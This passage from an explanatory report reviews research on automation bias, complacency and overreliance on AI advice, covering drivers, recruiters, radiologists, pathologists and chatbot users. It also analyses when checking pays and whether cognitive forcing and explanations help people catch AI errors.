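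Working in pairs didn't help either. In another experiment by Skitka, 144 students worked alone or in pairs, and the pairs missed as many unannounced events and followed as many wrong instructions as the individuals. Adding the word "Verify" to every instruction made no difference. Explaining both kinds of error to students beforehand reduced the average number of wrong instructions they followed from 3.8 to 2.6 out of six, but it had no effect on how many events they missed.

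In a 2010 review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey explained complacency and automation bias as overlapping results of how people distribute their attention. When several tasks compete, people shift attention away from the automated one, and the habit grows stronger each time this causes no visible harm. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that complacency affects experts as well as novices and that simple practice doesn't eliminate it.

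This makes sense if complacency is learned, because practice with a machine that works mostly gives people more experience of it working. Janhonen, Saadeh and colleagues (2025), who apply the theory to software that advises doctors, describe complacency as partly "learned carelessness" and see no reason why expertise should protect against it. The review's conclusion about simple practice doesn't rule out that practice with a machine that fails could help.

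### When skipping a check is sensible

Nobody should check everything. Whether a check is worthwhile depends on how often the machine is wrong, how likely the check is to find the error, what the error would cost and what the check costs:

checking pays if error rate × chance of catching the error × loss > cost of the check

Say that a wrong payment costs the clerk's firm $1,000, that her check catches 80% of errors and that it takes $10 worth of her time. Checking then pays only if the system gets more than 1.25% of payments wrong:

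$10 / (0.8 × $1,000) = 1.25%

At the original error rate of 0.5%, each check costs $10 and saves the firm $4 on average, so the clerk is right to stop checking every payment and is not being complacent. Definitions of complacency need a standard for how much checking is enough, and the formula provides one. Someone is complacent if she skips checks that would save more on average than they cost.

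Whether checking is worthwhile for someone depends on how much of the loss and the cost they bear. Suppose the clerk bears only a tenth of the loss, perhaps through a smaller bonus, but the whole cost of checking, because she has a daily target to meet. Checking is then worthwhile for her only if the error rate is above 12.5%. The table shows what happens if she checks 1,000 payments.

| Payments the system gets wrong | Loss that checking prevents | Clerk's share of that loss | Cost of checking | Who gains |
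|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | $4,000 | $400 | $10,000 | Nobody |
| 5% | $40,000 | $4,000 | $10,000 | The firm, but not the clerk |
| 15% | $120,000 | $12,000 | $10,000 | The firm and the clerk |

Suppose the new invoice layout raises the error rate from 0.5% to 5%. Without checks, the firm's losses rise from $5,000 to $50,000 per thousand payments, and checking everything would leave it $30,000 better off. The clerk doesn't check because she still thinks the error rate is 0.5%. Her decision was correct at that rate, but it now loses the firm money. Telling her about the change wouldn't be enough, because even at 5% checking costs her more than it saves her.

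The formula also leaves out a benefit of checking, which is that the firm learns something about the current error rate. If the clerk checks 50 randomly chosen payments in every thousand, she spends $500. At an error rate of 5%, she has an 87% chance of finding at least one error, compared with 18% at the old rate. One error doesn't prove that the system has got worse, but it is a good reason to check more. If she checks no payments, she won't learn of the problem until the auditors find it.

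The chance of catching an error can fall as well. If months of skimming reduce it from 80% to 20%, the break-even error rate for the firm rises from 1.25% to 5%, so she has less reason to look for errors as she gets worse at finding them. A loss of skill would have the same effect.

The students in the simulator may have been partly sensible to save effort. They lost little or nothing when they made an error, so even a glance at the gauges may have seemed more trouble than it was worth. But they underestimated the aid, thinking on average that it announced 81% of events when it announced 94%. They also didn't obviously put the attention they saved to good use, since their tracking was no better than that of the students without the aid. Those who felt that the aid let them off-load responsibility made more errors of both kinds, which seems more like leaving the job to a colleague than weighing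 whether checking was worth the effort.

### Looking without checking

Saving effort is an even weaker explanation when checking takes almost no effort. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018) reports three test-track experiments at Volvo Cars with 106 drivers. The drivers spent 30 minutes in a car that drove itself very reliably but needed their supervision. Then the vehicle in front pulled out of the lane and revealed a stationary car or a garbage bag, which the drivers had to avoid themselves.

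Of 76 drivers, 21 (28%) hit the object while looking straight at it. This is the source of the "almost 30 per cent" in The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*. The researchers had explained the system's limits and the driver's responsibilities. Reminders during the drive kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel but did not prevent the crashes. The drivers apparently saw the object and expected the car to deal with it. A later analysis of the same 76 drivers found that only those with high trust in the car crashed.

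So people can be complacent even when they look. The clerk may open the invoice, as the rules require, and look at the amount without asking whether it is right. Like Bainbridge's log, a record of which documents she opened, or for how long, would not show whether she had asked.

Drivers look away more as they get used to automation, over weeks as well as minutes. *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* describes a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body, of drivers who used Volvo's Pilot Assist on ordinary roads. After a month, they were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement as at the start. They were also more than 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as when they drove manually. This is evidence that checking declines in everyday use, but it doesn't show how many of these drivers would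 have missed a failure.

### Recruiters and long runs of correct AI output

An early test with AI in office work came from Dell’Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*. His model has the same logic as the clerk's calculation: the better the AI, the less a person gains from making an effort, so a better AI can lead to worse results overall. For example, if an AI is right 90% of the time and a reviewer finds and corrects 80% of its errors, the pair is right 98% of the time. Replace it with an AI that is right 97% of the time, and a reviewer who no longer bothers to check, and accuracy falls to 97%. (This assumes that she never spoils a correct answer, which is generous.)

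Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 résumés and gave some of them algorithmic recommendations. *Human-AI collaboration* (Collins, 2024) reports that the recruiters had to judge applicants' mathematical ability, and that their answers could be checked because the data came from an international test of adult skills. According to Big Think, recruiters with a higher-quality AI did worse than those with a lower-quality one, spent less time on each résumé and followed the recommendations blindly. They also failed to improve over time, while recruiters with the weaker AI became better at working with it.

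The experiment is better evidence that people adjust their effort to the quality of the tool than that they slowly stop noticing its errors, because 44 résumés can't show how attention declines over months. It is also often retold as a warning against good AI, but Collins's title asks whether it might be better for the human to be asleep at the wheel, and in some cases it would be. If the better algorithm alone was more accurate than the recruiters who used it, the firm's problem was that they didn't defer to it enough. Comparing two groups of recruiters can't show whether this was the case.

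In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) describes his own experiments on different forms of AI assistance. People relied more and more on systems that gave them direct answers instead of helping them deliberate. When such a system later gave wrong guidance, those who had come to rely on it were less able to detect even obvious errors. The theory of complacency predicts this sequence. The article gives no figures, so it doesn't show how large the effect was or how many correct answers it took to produce it.

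Evidence on very long runs of correct AI output is thin, mainly because such experiments are expensive. The studies that Berger and colleagues reviewed typically used about 30 cases. If the AI erred once in 100 cases, only about one participant in four would see an error. Researchers therefore tend to use an AI that fails far more often than one a firm would buy, or they plant an error at the end. In May 2026 researchers were still publishing plans for the basic experiment, in which 200 people would look for phishing emails with an AI that is right many times in a row and then fails.

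### From dials to documents

In office work, as in the simulator experiments, monitoring competes with other tasks. Amazon reportedly requires senior engineers to sign off on AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues, according to The Straits Times. If those engineers also have their own code to write, they are in much the same position as the students who had to operate a joystick while monitoring.

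Parasuraman and colleagues found that people noticed failures very well when monitoring was their only task. But the sessions in that experiment lasted 30 minutes, which is about as long as Bainbridge thought anyone could keep watching. The result is therefore little evidence that reviewers with no other work would still notice failures late in a working day.

Failures were also much more frequent in the simulator. In the 1999 experiment, the aid went wrong 12 times in little more than an hour. The clerk's system would make 12 errors in 2,400 payments, which might take her weeks to process. She would be reminded less often that the system can fail, so complacency could well be worse in her office than in the laboratory.

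On the other hand, the clerk can stop and think, because an invoice stays on the screen until somebody approves it. A gauge in the simulator returned to normal after ten seconds whether or not the student had responded. The half-hour limit comes from vigilance studies in which people watched displays where hardly anything happened, so it needn't apply to the clerk, who has to decide on every payment. She may also be accountable for the result, unlike a student who is there for course credit. These differences should make checking easier, though a large enough queue can remove this advantage.

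The students also had gauges that they knew to be correct, on the same screen as the aid. A clerk with the original invoice has something similar. A manager who reads an AI's summary of a 90-page contract has to find the relevant clause before she can check the summary against it, which takes far longer than glancing at a gauge. By the formula above, checking is worth her time only if the error rate is much higher or the loss from an error is much larger.

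## When do people follow wrong AI advice, and when do they reject good advice?

People tend to follow wrong AI advice when it looks plausible and nothing prompts them to doubt it. They tend to reject good advice when it contradicts their own view or when they have seen the system make mistakes. People make both errors even when they are paying attention.

Published figures for how often people follow wrong AI advice range from 7% to 80%, largely because researchers count different things.

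### Reasoning problems with an unreliable chatbot

The 80% comes from *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026), which reports three experiments with 1,372 participants and 9,593 trials (one person answering one question). Shaw and Nave adapted the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which each question has an answer that seems obvious but is wrong. In the best-known question from the original test, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, and the task is to work out the price of the ball. The correct answer is 5 cents. Most people first think of 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20.

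In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot (GPT-4o) as often as they liked. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to about half of the questions and the obvious but wrong answer to the rest, with a short justification either way. People working alone got 46% of the questions right. Those with the chatbot got 71% right when its answer was right and 32% when it was wrong, a gain of 25 percentage points and a loss of 14 (15 in the paper's abstract). The chatbot group's results include the questions on which participants never opened the chat, nearly half of the total.

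When participants opened the chat, they followed right answers 92.7% of the time and wrong answers 79.8% of the time, so they could tell the two apart to some extent. Across all three experiments, they followed 73.2% of the wrong answers they saw.

Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. In Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), Nave contrasts it with using a calculator, which does the sums while the person remains in charge of the reasoning.

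But the 80% doesn't show that people gave up thinking that often, because the chatbot's wrong answer was the one people commonly reach by themselves. Those working alone got more than half of the questions wrong. Some participants probably thought of 10 cents, then opened the chat and found that it agreed with them.

The chatbot's wrong answers lowered accuracy by 14.3 percentage points, and participants opened the chat on 52.8% of the questions it answered wrongly. If the chatbot had no effect when participants didn't open it, it caused about 27 extra errors for every 100 wrong answers they saw (14.3 / 0.528). They followed 80 of those 100, so in roughly 53 cases they would probably have been wrong anyway.

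People with the chatbot also rated their confidence higher, at 77 out of 100 on average, compared with 65 for those working alone. Their confidence did not clearly fall when more of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

The second experiment gave some participants only 30 seconds per question, which reduced unaided accuracy from 47% to 33%. Among people who used the chatbot at least twice, accuracy when it was right fell less, from 80% to 71%, and Shaw and Nave conclude that a correct AI reduces the effect of time pressure. Their pooled data give weaker support, because time pressure lowered accuracy by 13.5 points both on unaided questions and on those where the chatbot was right. There was no reliable sign that time pressure made people worse at telling the chatbot's right answers from its wrong ones, but when people in a hurry rejected a wrong answer, they usually failed to find the right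 one.

In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they were right. They rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, still less than half, while the other participants rejected 20%. They also followed slightly more of its right answers (92% against 88%). Because the same participants received both money and feedback, the experiment can't show which helped.

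### Radiologists and pathologists

Experts follow wrong advice too. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating. The radiologists believed these ratings came from a new AI product, but the researchers had made them up. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

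Radiologists at every level of experience rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the AI's suggestions were correct. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that when the suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists, 24.8% among the moderately experienced and 45.5% among the very experienced.

These falls in accuracy overstate the harm from wrong suggestions, because they are measured against accuracy with correct suggestions rather than accuracy without AI. Suppose a radiologist would rate 60% of the images correctly by herself, 80% with correct suggestions and 20% with wrong ones. Of the 60-point fall, 20 points would be the loss of the AI's help and 40 points would be harm from the wrong suggestions.

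A later eye-tracking experiment does include unaided reading. Ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI missed, their median detection rate fell from 71% unaided to 39% with AI. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that they also looked less often and for less time in these cases. The absence of a prompt was enough to mislead them into these errors of omission. The experiment was small, and the researchers deliberately chose many cases that the AI got wrong.

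The 7% comes from *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026). In the study, 28 pathology experts, more than half with over 15 years of experience, estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Two weeks later they judged the same images with estimates from a working AI model. An answer counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the minimum for one type of DNA test.

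Of the 560 estimates made with AI, 38 (7%) changed from right to wrong in line with wrong advice, and 29 changed from wrong to right in line with correct advice. By this count the AI did slightly more harm than good, although it brought the experts' estimates closer to the true percentage on average. Some of the 38 might have changed without AI, since someone who judges the same image by eye twice, two weeks apart, won't always give the same answer.

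The experts had only ten seconds for half of the images in each round. Wrong advice spoiled 19 estimates with the time limit and 19 without it, but the spoiled estimates were off by an average of 28 percentage points with the limit and 19 without it. The experts also gave the AI's advice more weight under time pressure.

### Why the figures differ so much

The table shows what each of these figures counts, and how often people made the same errors without AI.

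| Experiment | Figure | Share of what? | Errors without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning problems with a chatbot | 80% followed | Wrong answers that people saw after opening the chat | 54% |
| Mammograms, inexperienced readers | 80% rated wrongly | Images with a wrong suggestion | Not measured |
| Mammograms with eye tracking | 61% missed | Cancers that the AI missed | 29% |
| Tumour-cell estimates | 7% turned from right to wrong | All estimates made with AI | None, since only answers that started out right count |

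The pathology figure is low partly because it is a share of all 560 estimates. In many of these, bad advice could not have turned a right answer into a wrong one, because either the AI was right or the expert was already wrong. If experts started out right and received wrong advice in 140 cases, they switched to a wrong answer in 38 of them, or 27%.

The effect in the chatbot experiment looks much smaller as a share of all answers. The chatbot's wrong answers lowered accuracy by 14 points on about half of the questions, which comes to about 7% of all the answers people gave with the chatbot available. So the 80% and the 7% may describe a similar amount of damage. The close match is partly luck, because the chatbot figure is a net difference between groups and the other is a count of individual changes.

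People also accept wrong AI advice more often when the error is harder to spot. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) gave 2,784 online participants ten tables of greenhouse-gas emissions from company reports. Each table came with a figure "according to the AI", and participants had to say whether it was correct. The researchers had planted the errors. Participants caught 82% of the errors in which the number itself was garbled or invented, and about 77% of those in which it came from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of the errors that could be recognised only by applying the definitions on the screen.

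People don't always check an answer, though, even when checking is easy. Anyone can test the 10-cent answer to the bat-and-ball question in a few seconds by adding up the prices, but many people don't because the answer feels right and they see no reason to check it.

Expertise helps with both difficulties. A very experienced radiologist knows what a suspicious image looks like, so she is more likely to doubt a wrong rating. In the pathology experiment, people with more years of experience also relied less on the AI. But the very experienced radiologists still got more than half of the images wrong when the suggestion was wrong. Physicians who had completed 20 hours of AI training also reasoned less accurately when a language model's advice contained planted errors.

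The pathologists had another advantage, since they had already judged every image once without help. The radiologists gave a single rating with the suggestion available.

### Effort and attitudes to AI

Disagreeing with an AI often takes more work than agreeing. Beck and colleagues tested the effect of this by requiring half of their participants to enter the correct figure whenever they marked the AI's figure as wrong. These participants made fewer corrections and let more errors through than the other half.

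The results are more balanced than the abstract, which presents this as a drawback. The same participants changed fewer figures that were already right, and their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66%. The difference disappeared in a fuller statistical model. The extra work made people more reluctant to disagree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. If a system is nearly always right, that reluctance may prevent more mistakes than it causes.

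Whether participants first saw three correct AI figures or three wrong ones made no difference to how they handled the next seven. A bonus of 75 pence for the most accurate tenth of participants didn't improve accuracy either. This may mean that immediate feedback mattered more than money in the third chatbot experiment, though the bonus may have been too small or too hard to win.

Attitudes to AI mattered more. A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants had answered a survey about their views on AI. Sceptics caught more of the AI's errors than those who viewed it favourably. They also rejected more correct figures, but were more accurate overall. Shaw and Nave similarly found that people who trusted AI more followed more of the chatbot's wrong answers.

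The AI's figure was wrong in four of the last seven tables, the only ones that counted towards the results. Someone who rejected every figure without looking would therefore have been right 57% of the time. The experiment shows that sceptics do better when the AI is often wrong. They could well do worse with a more accurate system, so an employer should consider this error rate before seeking out sceptical reviewers.

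### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

People often stop using an algorithm after they see it make a mistake, even when it does better than people overall. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey described this as "algorithm aversion" in 2015. In 2019 Logg, Minson and Moore described "algorithm appreciation", a preference for an algorithm's judgement over a person's. Shaw and Nave say this preference is common in structured tasks.

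The two findings are compatible. A credit officer may trust a new scoring model until it rejects a firm she knows is sound, then discount its advice for months, even though she makes such mistakes more often than it does. Beck and colleagues cite evidence that people give an algorithm's failures disproportionate weight when they judge it.

Even people who appreciate algorithms may use them too little. Rosbach and colleagues report that in Logg's work people moved about 45% of the way from their first estimate towards the algorithm's, a weight of advice of 0.45. The usual figure in research on advice is about 0.3. But moving halfway is generally sensible when the advice is independent of a person's own estimate and about as accurate, so 0.45 is still slightly low. If the algorithm is more accurate than the person, they should move further.

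In the third chatbot experiment, feedback showed people that the chatbot was often wrong, yet they followed more of its right answers than people without feedback did. This does not rule out algorithm aversion, because the figures cover only the questions on which people opened the chat and would leave out anyone who gave up on the chatbot after its first mistake.

Experts also reject good advice because they already have an answer. The pathologists switched from their own earlier answer to the AI's side of the 25% threshold in only 67 of 560 estimates. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that the pathologists were reluctant to accept suggestions that contradicted them, whether the suggestions were right or wrong. The doctors reading knee scans in the data from Campagner and colleagues behaved similarly.

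People can also reject good advice because they don't know enough to recognise it. In one of the emissions tables, the AI's figure was correct, but participants needed to know two ways of counting emissions from purchased electricity to see this. Only 21% accepted the figure. A reviewer who lacks the relevant knowledge may therefore approve wrong figures and reject correct ones in the same report.

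None of this shows whether people respond to AI differently than they do to other advisers. To find out, researchers have to keep the advice the same and change only its supposed source. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) designed a preregistered experiment of this kind in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, and Silicon Canals reports that 1,339 teachers in Greece took part. The teachers reviewed student work with a deliberately wrong mark, either too harsh or too lenient, which the researchers attributed to a person or to an AI. One piece of work deserved an eight but had a five, and the screen showed everything a teacher needed to spot the error. The work and the error are the same under either label, so the difficulty of the task can't explain a difference in how well teachers correct the mark. Testing both harsh and lenient marks also helps to separate deference to AI from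 a general wish to be kind to students.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes another experiment in which identical wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy to a similar extent whether it supposedly came from an AI system or a human expert.

But similar averages can hide differences between people. Pearson, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*, asked 295 people to judge whether 80 faces were real or computer-generated. They saw guidance, supposedly from people or from AI, that was correct only half of the time. Participants with more positive attitudes to AI were worse at telling real faces from generated ones when the guidance supposedly came from AI, whereas trust in people made no difference among those given human guidance. An AI label might therefore lead enthusiasts to defer more and sceptics to defer less, with little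 effect on the average, though the experiment with doctors did not test this.

### When following the advice is the right choice

It is tempting to regard everyone who follows wrong advice as irrational, but a person who doesn't know which recommendations are wrong may do best to follow them all. Suppose a model is right about 90% of loan applications and an officer working alone is right about 70%. If they choose between yes and no and their errors are independent, the chance that the model is right when they disagree is

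model's accuracy × officer's error rate / (model's accuracy × officer's error rate + officer's accuracy × model's error rate)

which is 0.9 × 0.3 / (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1), or 79%. Unless something in the file tells her that this case is different, she should give way every time. She will then follow 100% of the model's wrong recommendations and still make fewer mistakes than she would by trusting herself. Shaw and Nave also accept that deferring to a better system can be the best choice.

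Their data support this. The table compares people's accuracy without and with the chatbot. The first figure in the last column is the midpoint of the published results for right and wrong answers.

| Condition | Without the chatbot | With a chatbot that was wrong about half the time |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 46% | 51% |
| Second experiment, no time limit | 47% | 52% |
| Second experiment, 30 seconds per question | 33% | 39% |
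| Third experiment, no rewards or feedback | 42% | 50% |
| Third experiment, rewards and feedback | 64% | 63% |

Even a chatbot that was wrong half the time improved people's results whenever they were less accurate than the chatbot on their own. It did not help in the last condition, where people working alone were clearly better than the chatbot. The unaided figures in the second and third experiments come from a single question per person, so small differences between rows mean little.

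An adviser that is right half the time is useful only because these questions have many possible answers. When the question is whether a face is real or fake, following such an adviser is no better than tossing a coin.

Planted errors also make the harm look more frequent than it would be at work. If e is the share of the chatbot's answers that are wrong, the first experiment suggests that access to it changes accuracy by

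(1 − e) × 25 points − e × 14 points

When the chatbot is wrong 50% of the time, people gain about 5 points from using it. If it were wrong 5% of the time, they would gain about 23 points, with wrong answers taking away less than one point. People would be better off without the chatbot only if it were wrong more than about 64% of the time.

Results from real breast screening are also reassuring. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes the Swedish MASAI trial of 105,934 women, in which AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading by two people. It also reduced the reading workload by 44%. Cancers discovered between screening rounds, which would be more common if readers were missing more, were no more frequent with AI. The trial tested one system in one national programme, but it is better evidence about everyday screening than an experiment in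 which 12 of 40 suggestions are wrong.

However, the calculation assumes that people would respond to errors the same way if errors were rarer. If people check less because the system is nearly always right, they will accept a larger share of its errors. Laboratory experiments may therefore overestimate how often people receive wrong advice and underestimate how likely they are to accept it.

Average accuracy also leaves out how the errors are distributed. Beck and colleagues cite research in which people made more systematic errors when they worked from machine suggestions than when they worked alone. If 50 loan officers at different banks use their own judgement, they will probably turn away different creditworthy firms, and a firm that one refuses may get a loan from another. If they all follow a model that underrates seasonal businesses, they may all refuse the same creditworthy seasonal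 business.

People also need to know how accurate a system is to have good reason to defer to it. The participants in the chatbot experiments had no record of the chatbot's accuracy and got no feedback, so they could discover that it was often wrong only by working out the answers themselves. Most of them gained from following it, but they had little basis for expecting to. A bank's loan officers have a better basis for deferring if they can compare the model's track record with their own.

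## What makes people check AI advice better?

People check AI advice better when checking is easy and when they have a cue about which advice to doubt. Procedures that slow them down have had more mixed results, and explanations can make wrong advice more convincing.

A remedy for overreliance can also look better than it is. Suppose a bank's model is right about 900 of 1,000 loan applications, and a credit officer accepts 95% of its right recommendations and 80% of its wrong ones. If each decision is a yes or no, she gets 875 right. After the bank introduces a remedy, she accepts only 60% of the wrong recommendations. If she still accepts 95% of the right ones, her total rises to 895, but if she now accepts only 85% of them, it falls to 805. Overreliance drops by the same amount in both cases, so a researcher who measures only overreliance can't tell whether she has become better at distinguishing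 right advice from wrong or just more distrustful.

### Making people think first

*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) traces cognitive forcing to medicine and aviation, where professionals use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" to interrupt snap judgements. The theory is that people accept plausible advice by instinct and will notice more errors if something makes them stop and reason.

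*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca and colleagues, 2021) brought the idea to AI advice. In its experiment, 199 people looked at photographs of meals and tried to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that was low in them. A simulated AI made suggestions, but on a quarter of the meals it failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrates. Some participants saw the suggestion immediately, with an explanation. Others had to either make their own choice first, wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, or click a button to see it.

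The table shows how often people picked the right ingredient to remove. The last row is an estimate that follows from the other two.

| | No AI | Suggestion and explanation at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| When the AI was right (estimate) | 40% | 72% | 67% |

Forcing reduced the share of wrong suggestions that people followed from 64% to 48%, though they still did much worse on meals where the AI was wrong than people without any AI. It didn't improve performance over all meals, because people also seem to have made less use of the right suggestions. The estimated loss of 5 points there is small enough to be chance, but *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) also describes forcing as reducing reliance on correct advice.

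If those effects are about right, forcing helps people tell right advice from wrong, but it raises overall accuracy only when more than about 21% of the advice is wrong. It adds 19 points of accuracy when the AI is wrong and takes away 5 when it is right. With an AI that is wrong 5% of the time, forcing would lower accuracy by nearly 4 points and take extra time.

Participants in this experiment found the forcing designs more complex, but they liked and trusted them only slightly less, and those differences could be due to chance. Researchers often cite the experiment as showing that people dislike the designs that help them most, but the ratings are too weak to support that. Buçinca and colleagues did find that people who liked and trusted their system more did worse when its suggestions were wrong. A bank that lets its officers vote for the most pleasant screen may therefore not get the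 one that best helps them catch bad suggestions.

Forcing doesn't always reduce overreliance either. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Three forcing procedures failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations, particularly among people with a low "need for cognition", who don't much enjoy hard thinking and presumably need forcing most.

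Ghosh and colleagues tested forcing with a language model, where people have more to review than a single suggestion. For each of five writing tasks, 214 participants read a plan and a draft based on it, both by GPT-4o. The researchers had planted an error, such as a missing step, in three of the plans. One group first answered short questions about the plan's assumptions. A second chose the plan's most critical step and considered what would happen if that step changed or failed. A third group did both, and a fourth did neither.

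People given the questions about assumptions accepted the fewest faulty drafts, and people given the "what if" questions accepted the most. The difference between these two groups was clear, but neither differed reliably from people given no questions, so the experiment doesn't establish that asking either kind of question is better than asking none. Participants found doing both exercises the most helpful, although it didn't reliably reduce their errors.

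The paper also contains an unexplained contradiction. In the simple comparison, the assumptions group had the most accurate feedback, but in a fuller statistical model it had lower odds of accurate feedback than the group with no questions. Ghosh and colleagues call the two analyses consistent. The model also reverses which tasks were hardest, so the researchers may have coded its outcome backwards. Until they clear this up, the result is weak support for any of the prompts.

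### When explanations help and when they mislead

An explanation is supposed to let people judge whether the AI's advice is sound. But people can also take the explanation as a sign of competence and trust the advice more without examining the reasons.

*Unveiling the hidden layer* (Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, 2026) found signs that explanations can both help and hurt, in a study of 200 people who classified prices with an AI's help. Explanations made the AI seem more transparent, and people who found it transparent were less likely to give up a right answer for wrong advice. But people who found it transparent also thought it more competent and held it more responsible for the result, and both attitudes were associated with giving up right answers more often. No comparable effects appeared when the advice was right. The researchers randomised only the explanations, so the links between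 attitudes and errors are correlations.

Whether an explanation helps depends partly on how much work it saves. Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this in five studies with 731 participants, who had to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. In one version, the AI only named an exit. In another, it also highlighted the route, which went through a wall when the AI was wrong.

On small and medium mazes, the highlighted route made no clear difference to how often people accepted wrong exits. Small mazes are easy to solve, so people gained little from having a route to check. On the largest mazes, 50 squares by 50, the route did reduce overreliance, because following a coloured line is far quicker than solving the maze. Overall accuracy also rose, which suggests that people were not just rejecting all the AI's advice. When the AI wrote out the same route as a list of directions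 ("left, left, up"), however, people followed wrong advice about as often as with no explanation.

Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that overreliance is partly a choice, in which people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain. By this logic, an explanation helps if it makes checking much easier than doing the task. If a manager has an AI's summary of a 90-page contract, three paragraphs on why the termination terms are favourable don't help her much, because she would still have to find the terms to test them. A link to the clause on page 61 would let her check in a minute.

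The maze results are a best case, though, because every wrong answer came with a visible flaw. A language model can give a wrong recommendation with reasons that all look right. And if the summary leaves out an exception on page 84, a link to the clause on page 61 won't help the manager find it.

Some designers try to combine explanations with forcing by showing only part of the reasoning, so that people have to work out the rest. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* tested this with 264 people finding the shortest path through a network and 210 people correcting spelling and grammar, and partial explanations reduced overreliance. But according to *AI Watchdog*, partial solutions work better than no explanation but less well than the complete solution. One would expect this if ease of checking matters more than effort.

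### Explanations from language models

The largest test with doctors is by Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They had 101 American radiologists diagnose 20 real cases each, from a short description and at least one scan. One group worked without AI, and the others saw GPT-4's output in one of three formats. The researchers did not correct the model's errors.

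| Format | Model's diagnosis right | Radiologists' gain over working without AI | Wrong diagnoses they followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points (−1.8 to 11.8) | 25–31% |
| Five possible diagnoses, most likely first | 65% (first on the list) | 2.5 points (−4.0 to 9.0) | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points (5.3 to 19.2) | 30% |

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians find and correct the model's errors. The last column doesn't support this very well, because radiologists who saw the reasoning followed wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw hardly any explanation.

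Part of the gain came from better advice. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step also made it right on one more case in 20, which could explain up to 5 of the 7 percentage points that separate this format from the bare diagnosis. When the researchers kept only the cases on which the model was equally right or wrong in every format, the advantage of step-by-step reasoning was no longer significant. There was still an advantage in a different analysis that kept all the cases and adjusted for whether the advice was right. But this adjustment can't show whether the reasoning made radiologists better at spotting errors or more willing to accept good advice.

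More worryingly, when radiologists saw a list of five diagnoses and the top one was wrong, they still followed it most of the time. Doctors routinely draw up such lists to avoid settling on an answer too soon, but this one may have made the radiologists feel that somebody had already considered the alternatives.

### Why the reviews seem to disagree

*Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviewed 35 studies with 19,774 participants and found that explanations often fail to improve accuracy or reduce automation bias. Technical explanations can strengthen misplaced trust, and so can very simple ones, especially among less experienced professionals who know little about AI. Romeo and Conti thought it more promising to get people to verify advice themselves. Their review may have missed some of the more successful designs because they searched specifically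 for studies of automation bias and overreliance and excluded conference papers, where computer scientists publish much of their work on explanations.

By contrast, the October 2026 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues found that people gained more from generative AI, compared with working alone, in experiments where the AI explained its advice than in those where it didn't (p = 0.002). They regard this as an idea to test in future experiments, because the studies with explanations may differ from the rest in many ways.

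Both findings can be true, because Vaccaro and colleagues measured overall performance and Romeo and Conti were interested in what happens when the AI is wrong. Suppose an explanation makes people accept more of everything. Their acceptance of right advice rises from 80% to 90%, and their acceptance of wrong advice rises from 60% to 75%. For 100 yes/no decisions, they would get these results:

| AI is right on | Right decisions without explanations | Right decisions with explanations |
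|---|---|---|
| 90 of 100 cases | 76 | 83.5 |
| 50 of 100 cases | 60 | 57.5 |

The explanation makes people worse at rejecting wrong advice in both rows. With an accurate AI this hardly matters, because people also reject less of the right advice, and the experiment counts as a success for explanations. When half the cases contain planted errors, the same explanation looks harmful. An organisation with an accurate system might reasonably want explanations just so that its staff reject less right advice, but it shouldn't expect them to get better at catching errors.

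### Showing how confident the AI is

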